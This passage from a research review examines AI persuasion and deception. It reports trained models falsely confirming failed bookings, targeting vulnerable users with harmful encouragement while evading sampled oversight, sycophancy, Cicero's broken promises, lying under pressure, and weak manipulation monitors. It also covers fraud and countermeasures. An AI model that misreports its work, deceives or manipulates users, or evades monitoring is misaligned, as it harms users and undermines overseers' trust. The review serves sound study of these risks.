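where β is the strength of the penalty. The old odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. With β = 0.1, they rise to 0.25 × 1.5¹⁰, which is about 14, so the chatbot now calls the book ready about 94% of the time. A modest preference among the raters has become a near-universal habit. With a much stronger penalty, β = 1, encouragement would rise only from 20% to 27%.

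The same process can reward invented evidence. If an answer falsely adds that most literary agents are looking for slow openings this year, raters who find it more convincing and don't check the claim will score it higher. Raters who had read the novel would probably have preferred the truth, and training would then have made the chatbot more honest. The danger comes from the difference between what raters approve of and what they would approve of if they knew everything relevant.

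### Two early demonstrations

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happens with real people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. Judges had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output after the models were trained, though it was barely more often correct. The share of incorrect output they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one story experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained models invented more convincing statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' simple tests.

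Much of this may have come from mistakes in the set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the stories were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model didn't see the story. The model being trained could not learn to answer correctly, and its score did not depend on correctness, so it could only learn to sound correct.

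When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model that was allowed to reason, overall accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as the score increased. They could not afford to repeat the human judging or the other experiments. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score increased, so the shortening does not fully explain the original result.

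The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. It is still a fair illustration of what gets rewarded when reward depends on approval and neither the model nor its judge has the facts, similar to the case of the raters who had not read the novel.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

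In another scenario, users told the model about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. Most responded well to sound advice, but a few, whom the researchers had described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sound advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some scenarios but led to subtler manipulation in others.

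The researchers chose which users would reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group without anyone pointing the group out. Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critique accepts that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and questions only how strong that incentive is when the approval comes from trained raters rather than users.

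### Flattery in products that people use

In the clearest real case, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update combined several changes, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

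Users may have little reason to complain about flattery. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered personal conflicts with help from either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who had the flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why users felt less need to make amends.

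The model that gave worse advice got better ratings, which is a problem for any company that measures quality by user satisfaction. A flattering model can get those ratings without saying anything false, just by leaving out the other side of a quarrel.

### Honesty tests

A test of honesty has to distinguish lies from mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by first asking a model a question neutrally, then asking about the same fact in a scenario that gives it a reason to lie, such as being the publicist for a company with something to hide. The model has lied if its second answer contradicts its first. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, it is inaccurate but not dishonest.

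Many leading models lied often under this pressure. Larger models knew more facts but were no more honest. This matters for the argument that useful abilities make deception possible, because it suggests that honesty does not improve with knowledge unless developers work on it separately.

The test is weaker evidence of what models do without an assigned role or motive. The researchers supplied both, as in the simulated insider-trading experiment, so a model playing a publicist may just be following instructions. This is somewhat reassuring for users whose chatbot has no such instructions, but not for users of a chatbot run by a company that is selling something, because the company may have given it similar ones.

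### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner, and their makers usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. About two-fifths of the 1,200 replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One app, designed to support well-being, never did this, so companion apps can be built without such pressure.

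In an experiment, American adults then chatted with a companion that used these tactics or one that didn't. The most effective tactics kept people talking up to 14 times as much after they had said goodbye. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Manipulative tactics clearly worked here, unlike in the policy studies with Gemini. The results are compatible, because getting someone to send another message is much easier than changing their mind about a policy.

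Attachment that forms over weeks is harder to study. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the study doesn't show how much of the loneliness the chatbot caused. An experiment could test this by randomly limiting how long some people use a companion chatbot each day.

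### Cicero and the question of intention

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy. Players negotiate alliances in private and then all move at once. Promises are not binding, and people often break them. Cicero combined a language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, with a planning program that predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's. The language model wrote messages to fit the chosen plan. Across 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

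Meta tried to make Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing AI, largely honest, and described it that way. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) disputed that description using Meta's own game records. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Meta's reply addressed the danger to the public but did not contest what happened in the game. The company said it had no plans to use the work in its products, and that Cicero was purely a research project that could only play Diplomacy.

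Breaking a promise is not always deception. If Cicero meant to keep its word and then found a better move, it did not deceive England. Park and colleagues chose the North Sea case because Cicero made its plan before the promise. Some people would still object that Cicero could not have intended to deceive anyone, because that requires a belief about what the other person thinks and a wish to make them think something false, and a program that produces likely messages to suit a plan may have neither.

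Park and colleagues avoid this dispute by using a definition that doesn't require intent. Under their definition, a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs that serve some other goal. An atlas with an error misleads every reader, but it doesn't deceive them because the error serves no such goal. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues meets the definition because its false confirmations earned it approval.

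This definition treats a fixed habit and a flexible plan alike, although they call for different remedies. Retraining on a few examples might stop an assistant that merely repeats a rewarded phrase, but an assistant that works out what each user will believe could find another lie. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by letting their trained models write out their reasoning before answering. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but the models mostly justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

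The same models gave their worst advice to vulnerable users, which looks more calculated. But a simple learned association between signs of dependence and encouragement would produce the same result, without the model representing what the user believed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test such a model with a user who shows every sign of dependence but says plainly that they will give encouragement a thumbs-down. The model would still encourage this user if it relied on the association, but not if it worked out what would please each person.

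## Reaching people outside experiments

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' political views would probably be more subtle. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much a subtle attempt could achieve when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

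### Eight weeks of covert arguments

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search and voice, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks before the experiment so that it would feel familiar. People who already used another assistant brought a summary of their preferences to the new service.

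Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and paid them to hold at least ten chatbot conversations a week on topics of their choice. In the covert group, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per session. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. After eight weeks, one of these two groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI, like those in earlier experiments.

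The researchers chose UBI because most Americans have no settled view of it and it is easy to bring up when somebody asks about jobs, money or AI. But the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI.

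| | Covert arguments for eight weeks | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued for | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking that side on a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

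The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building up.

Since many people never met the arguments, the average understates what happened to those who did. If the arguments had no effect on the 40% who were never exposed, the whole shift came from the other 60%, and the effect on them was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD.

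Velez and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a stricter definition of exposure, which required the chatbot to have argued its assigned side and not just mentioned UBI. The instructions raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, which gives an adjusted effect of 0.068 SD. Under either definition, the adjusted effect is less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. The rarity of exposure therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and the arguments that did reach people must also have been weak.

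Covert persuasion probably had less effect partly because it was shorter. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about UBI came to 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the overt one. People also answered the survey right after the overt conversation but sometimes weeks after a covert argument. Among those whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the adjusted covert effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt one. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who happened to talk about the economy that day may differ from the rest. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no further.

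The instructions could change opinions when people were specifically asked to discuss the topic. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the researchers had asked everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot and had told half of the chatbots to present it favourably. That shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. They used and trusted it as much as the others did, but they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

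It is hard to say whether a determined company would do better or worse. The experiment covered a single issue, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. Payment also kept participants talking to a chatbot they might otherwise have dropped. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have put them on guard. The researchers also gave the models only mild instructions and did not train them to persuade. A company could have its chatbot argue more often and at greater length, but users would then be more likely to notice.

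### From a text message to a changed mind

A political campaign usually can't put its arguments into the AI assistant someone uses every day. It has to contact people, get their attention, get a reply and keep the conversation going before it can change anyone's mind, and it loses people at every step.

Several campaigns in the 2026 American midterms used language models to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that work from campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and in some cases try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a human nearly always writes and sends the opening message, and the AI takes over only if the voter answers.

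Few voters reply to AI texts. Tadepalli, citing the CBS report, gives a reply rate of 1.7% for one campaign. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Both claims can be true if the firm texted each person several times. In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), a group backing the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, reported texting more than 1.1 million undecided voters and getting over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%. These figures come from people who sell or use the technology and have no reason to understate them.

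Most people who reply to the chatbots stop soon afterwards. Tadepalli reports that 10% to 20% of the people who answered the campaign's chatbots stayed engaged for an hour or more. Vector Political gave NPR the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which can take much less than an hour.

Suppose that a campaign texts 1,000 people, 1.7% reply and 15% of those stay for a proper conversation. That leaves two or three people. If the conversation raises lasting support by 5 percentage points, which is about what a chatbot achieved after a month in one survey experiment, the campaign gains

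1,000 × 0.017 × 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13 supporters,

or one for roughly every 8,000 people it texts. Ordinary texts do more than that simply by reminding people to vote. According to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*, they raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people.

The calculation suggests that getting more people to answer the bot would help much more than making it more persuasive. Doubling its effect on each person who stays in the conversation would still yield only about one new supporter for every 4,000 people texted. The calculation leaves out other things campaigns want from these bots, such as learning that a voter is unhappy about property taxes, which is useful even if the bot changes nobody's mind.

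### What a persuaded voter costs

AI could still be worth using if the few people it persuades come cheaply. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.)

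In a survey experiment on college tuition for illegal immigrants, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first. After a month, the effect of each was about 5 points. The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of reaching one person by the assumed lasting effect on that person.

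| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific, a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

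The chatbot's advantage depends entirely on the assumed effects. Chen and colleagues kept the chatbot's effect at its full survey value but cut the video advertisement's to 1% of it, since viewers at home are less attentive than paid participants. That was the lowest figure from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected the advertisement to keep 14% of its effect, at which rate it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. The advertisement is cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once it keeps a little over 2% of its effect.

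The chatbot probably deserves a smaller discount than the video, because someone who chooses to write back is paying at least some attention. It still deserves some discount, because Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through Meta. The estimates therefore don't establish that AI is the cheaper method. More persuasive models would make it more competitive, since doubling the lasting effect halves the cost per voter.

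The number of people willing to chat sets a separate limit. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1 for a conversation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Despite the payment, this was the same as the reply rate in Wisconsin. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would produce an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes.

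### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent far more on AI-made advertisements, which don't need a reply, than on texting bots. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, reported estimated spending on these advertisements of $50,000 for the 2024 elections and over $137 million for the 2026 campaign by late October. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that the total reached $187 million and that about 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

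These sums are what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, and they include any advertisement "generated or enhanced" with AI. They are also too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for pictures that looked artificial. All three methods would miss a convincing AI advertisement with no disclaimer, so the count is likely to leave out the advertisements most likely to deceive people.

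Republicans lost badly, and Tadepalli takes this as a sign that the advertisements did not work. He adds that effective AI messaging should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements.

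Election results can't show what the AI advertisements did, because Republicans embraced them while Democrats avoided them, so their effect is mixed up with every other reason people had for voting against Republicans in 2026. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race or fear losing. If the advertisements gained Republicans half a point while the national mood lost them five, the advertisements would look like a failure. Comparing the results with autumn polls helps only a little. Wesleyan's researchers were already finding AI advertisements in May, so the polls would have included any effect from the spring and summer, and polls can be four points off for reasons unrelated to advertising.

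The advertisements may have hurt the side that paid for them. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared in one advertisement among television sets playing AI-made attacks on him, and ran another with the line "Made by humans, not AI." He won. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), says that distrust of AI is one thing the left and right agree on, and that Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotations. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor points out in the same article that an artificial advertisement can still affect viewers emotionally when they recognise it as artificial. This fits the experiments in which people were influenced by a fake confession despite having been warned about it.

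A campaign could settle much of this by making one version of an advertisement with AI and another without, then showing each in randomly chosen areas. This would measure only what AI-generated pictures add to an advertisement, not the ability to argue with someone who replies, which the conversation experiments measured.

### The experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested that ability on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments there. Some were tailored to the original poster's age, sex, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts.

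In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. However, they had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, so the two groups may have answered different kinds of posts at different speeds. A delta is also a public courtesy, not only a report of a changed mind. And people come to this forum to hear the other side, so commenters already had the attention that the texting campaigns failed to get.

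The accounts also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a male rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Forum users have no way to check invented experience and may feel unable to dispute it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the accounts' success came from it and how much from their arguments.

Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards, and told users about it in April 2025. The moderators objected that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics committee again. The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the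 platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

The researchers replied that telling people would have made the experiment impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that society needs to know what malicious users could do. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish. Their first argument has some merit, since people who expect an AI may respond differently. But it doesn't justify impersonating abuse survivors, which the researchers could have avoided without revealing that the commenter was an AI. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion on people who have agreed to take part and know they may encounter it.

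### Influence operations

Governments and firms that run fake accounts have no such ethical constraints, and AI companies sometimes publish what they find when they catch one using their models. OpenAI's first such report, from 2024, described five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke violence or a change of policy. None of the five scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes. Some operators got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

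In 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run more than 100 invented political personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts spread widely, but the operator seemed to want long-running relationships more than popular posts. The operation would therefore score low on a scale based on how far posts spread, whether or not it worked.

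Company reports also cover only operations that the companies caught on their own systems. Operators who run an open-weight model on private computers will not appear in these reports, and those who avoid suspicion are less likely to appear. The reports are good evidence that many operations fail to find an audience, but they can't show how many succeed unnoticed, and they don't measure anyone's beliefs.

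Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts they changed anybody's mind. He is probably right about a single post from an unknown account, but hundreds of accounts might make an opinion look more common than it is, even if no single post is convincing.

### Fraud by email and text

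A message that persuades almost nobody is of little use to a political campaign but can be very profitable for a criminal. Suppose a million people receive a message and one in 10,000 acts on it. A campaign would gain 100 votes, while a fraudster who takes $2,000 from each victim would gain $200,000.

Controlled studies suggest that AI can write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link, at least as well as people can. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent such emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. Fully automated AI emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12%. Clicking a link doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, and people who have joined a study may open emails they would otherwise ignore.

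A 2025 study of romance fraud, in which a scammer builds up a relationship before asking for money, compared AI with human operators over a week of text conversations. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a harmless request from it, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study had only 22 participants, so the difference is a few people. The result still matters because the study tested the kind of slow, repeated contact that the political experiments left out. Romance fraud takes a lot of patient messaging, and an AI can keep up thousands of such conversations at once.

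Neither study shows how much money people lose to AI-written messages, and, as with cloned voices, reports from victims are a poor guide.

### The dispute over real-world influence

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Participants give the chatbot their attention and trust it by default, and their willingness to discuss an issue at length suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon accepts that AI can persuade people and now does so very cheaply, but he thinks that getting someone's attention is the difficult part and that changing a settled view is harder still. Linch is sceptical too, because so little influence has shown up so far.

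The texting figures and the field experiment support them. Reply rates were near 1%, and the field experiment found a tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion in the same sample. People also seldom bring up politics with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

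The main weakness in the sceptical case is that nobody could detect a small effect from election results. A simple survey experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between them. Polls are much smaller and have no control group. The best estimate for the covert chatbot was a shift of one point, and Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election. A company with tens of millions of users could therefore change a close result, and nobody could prove it from the votes. Tadepalli's evidence rules out the huge effects that the phrase "superhuman persuasion" suggests, but not small ones.

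He also deliberately limits his argument to political and social media persuasion, setting aside cases such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. It mostly doesn't cover fraud either. A fraudster needs to reach only a few lonely or distracted people, so the low reply rates that make texting a poor way to win an election are not much of an obstacle.

People's attention may also become easier to get. Personal agents, assistants that read someone's messages, make purchases and arrange appointments for them, already have their users' attention for hours a week. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their lives. But participants in their experiment used an assistant every week and still heard very little about UBI, so an assistant that has someone's attention does not necessarily have it for a particular subject.

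The obstacle is much smaller when the user has asked about the subject. UBI came up in about one conversation in thirty, but an agent asked to find a mattress or a pension will discuss that product every time. It can also steer the choice without making any argument, by leaving out the better product, and the user is unlikely to notice. The results for UBI are therefore weak evidence about commercial influence.

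## Limiting harmful influence while keeping the useful abilities

A shopping agent must be able to identify the best mattress either to recommend it or to hide it, so removing the harmful ability would also damage the useful one. Limiting persuasion in conversation has the same problem. In the debater experiments, the AI lost its lead over human experts when the researchers shortened its replies and made people wait for them, but those limits would also make a chatbot a poor source of advice about a drug's side effects.

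Developers and lawmakers have therefore mostly tried to limit harmful uses without removing the ability itself. They can intervene during training, when a request arrives, while people are using the model, or by changing what the listener sees on screen.

### Training models to be honest

Honesty training is meant to stop a model from lying without reducing the model's knowledge. In the insider-trading experiments by Onyame and colleagues, the training cut sustained deception in teams of models by about three-quarters and barely affected their scores on problem-solving tests.

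Those tests did not cover fiction, where the training could weaken a model's abilities more. A novelist who asks for a con man's letter to a widow wants convincing lies. An honest model can write them, because the novelist knows they are lies, but a model that has learned to avoid false statements everywhere might refuse or write an unconvincing letter. Researchers could measure this by having readers rate stories that a model wrote before and after the training.

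Honesty training also does little to prevent true statements that mislead. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, a model with a covert goal changed many people's minds about an investment despite an instruction not to deceive anyone. Training a model to be fair as well as truthful is harder because someone has to decide what a fair answer would include.

### Refusing requests

Refusing some requests doesn't make a model less useful for the requests it accepts. But a fraudster and a novelist may ask for exactly the same letter to a widow, and the model can't tell from the request who will receive the letter.

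Models also follow some plainly harmful instructions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used ordinary written instructions to tell Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a current commercial model, to steer people towards harmful choices, such as risky investments, without revealing that it had an agenda. It complied, and people's beliefs moved towards its aim by an average of 15 points out of 100. The researchers did not set out to test refusals, and King notes that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards separately from its research on manipulation.

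According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. In the *Science* experiments, its models argued for political positions with thousands of people. This isn't necessarily a failure, because arguing for a policy with evidence is not manipulation, but it means the prohibition does not cover most political persuasion.

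Stricter refusals would block legitimate work. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists systems that the European Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm. One sends people simulated phishing emails to teach them about security threats, and another uses subliminal techniques to help smokers quit. A model that refused to write any phishing email would be useless for that security training. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI defends letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The company benefits commercially from refusing less, but its concern about such restrictions is valid.

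Developers can preserve more legitimate uses by giving some customers more access than others. A security firm can prove who it is and why it needs phishing emails, but a novelist working at home would find this harder.

### Watching for misuse

Monitoring lets everyone use the model freely until a pattern of misuse appears, such as a hundred accounts praising the same policy. Company reports show that monitoring catches some influence operations, but they don't show what share it catches.

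Recognising manipulation from the text alone is much harder. Two members of Smith and colleagues' team independently labelled 100 of the AI's replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model doing the same job agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. Automated monitoring can't reliably enforce a rule when careful human readers disagree this much about how to apply it.

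Monitoring also costs money and reduces users' privacy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI introduced it because of cybersecurity risks, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide to what monitoring for manipulation would cost. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and may stop asking for advice if they think an employee could read the conversation.

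### Labelling AI messages

Labeling a message as AI-generated leaves its argument intact but apparently doesn't make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Researchers told one randomly chosen group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and showed a third no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

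The experiment can't rule out a small effect, and calling the model "expert" may have offset some of the distrust that a plainer label would cause. But the result fits the voter study and the fake-confession experiments, where people were influenced even though they knew about the AI.

The same result suggests that labels interfere very little with legitimate uses. For example, a health service could label its AI-written vaccine advice without making it much less convincing. Labels can also keep people from being misled about who is speaking. The Reddit accounts that posed as abuse survivors could not have done so with an honest label. As with watermarks, though, someone who wants to deceive people can leave the label out.

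### Warning people during the conversation

A label shows who wrote a message but not what the writer wants. DISARM, an interface that Smith and colleagues tested in a study published in October 2026, shows people the manipulative tactics in a conversation and the aim behind them.

The researchers analysed results from 488 Americans, who first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. Each chose a topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest, then exchanged seven to ten messages with an AI adviser that secretly tried to make them believe the statement on that topic. Before each reply, the adviser chose at most one of 17 manipulative tactics and one of five hidden aims, and it backed off when the person resisted.

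A computer randomly assigned 250 people to an ordinary chat window and 238 to DISARM. After the third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. Tags under the replies then identified emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When someone clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve.

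| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before the conversation | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Average shift towards the adviser's aim | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| How biased the advice seemed (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

DISARM therefore reduced the shift by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Only 4.6% of the messages from the DISARM group challenged the adviser's motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance, so people evidently discounted the advice without arguing.

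DISARM took the tactics and aims directly from the adviser's own plan, which a real warning system would not have. The researchers gave it the plan after their attempt to detect tactics from the text failed. But a company that gives its chatbot a hidden aim knows that aim, and a law could require it to tell users, for instance, that the chatbot earns a commission on sleep supplements. The experiment doesn't show how much such a disclosure would help by itself, since everyone in the DISARM group saw the notice, the tags and the explanations together.

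A larger gap is that nobody in the experiment talked to an honest adviser. If the same warnings appeared by mistake on sound medical advice, people might discount that advice too. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after the researchers revealed the manipulation, and belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further in the DISARM group. Adding a group with an honest adviser and occasional false warnings would show how much good advice people reject for each piece of bad advice they resist. Testing people again weeks later would also help, because they may learn to ignore warnings they see every day.

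### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the model. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't monitor its use, filter requests or withdraw it. The model's tendencies to refuse requests and to be honest are stored in its weights, which further training can change. For example, Williams and colleagues further trained a safety-trained Llama model, and it learned to lie to users. Onyame and colleagues made open-weight models more honest, but someone else could train them to be less honest.

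A small downloadable model can also be persuasive enough to matter. In the *Science* experiments, the smallest Llama model was that persuasive when a second model selected its replies.

OpenAI's framework for severe risks partly accounts for retraining by calling for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse, with further training if the company plans to release the weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) permits the release of weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. It also acknowledges that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. For example, a fraudster refused by one model can switch to another.

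Open weights have benefits too. Researchers used them for several of the experiments on deception and honesty, and a clinic can run an open model without sending patients' questions to an outside company. Safeguards outside the model still work when its weights are open. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer whichever model the scammer used, and a platform can remove fake accounts.

### What European law prohibits

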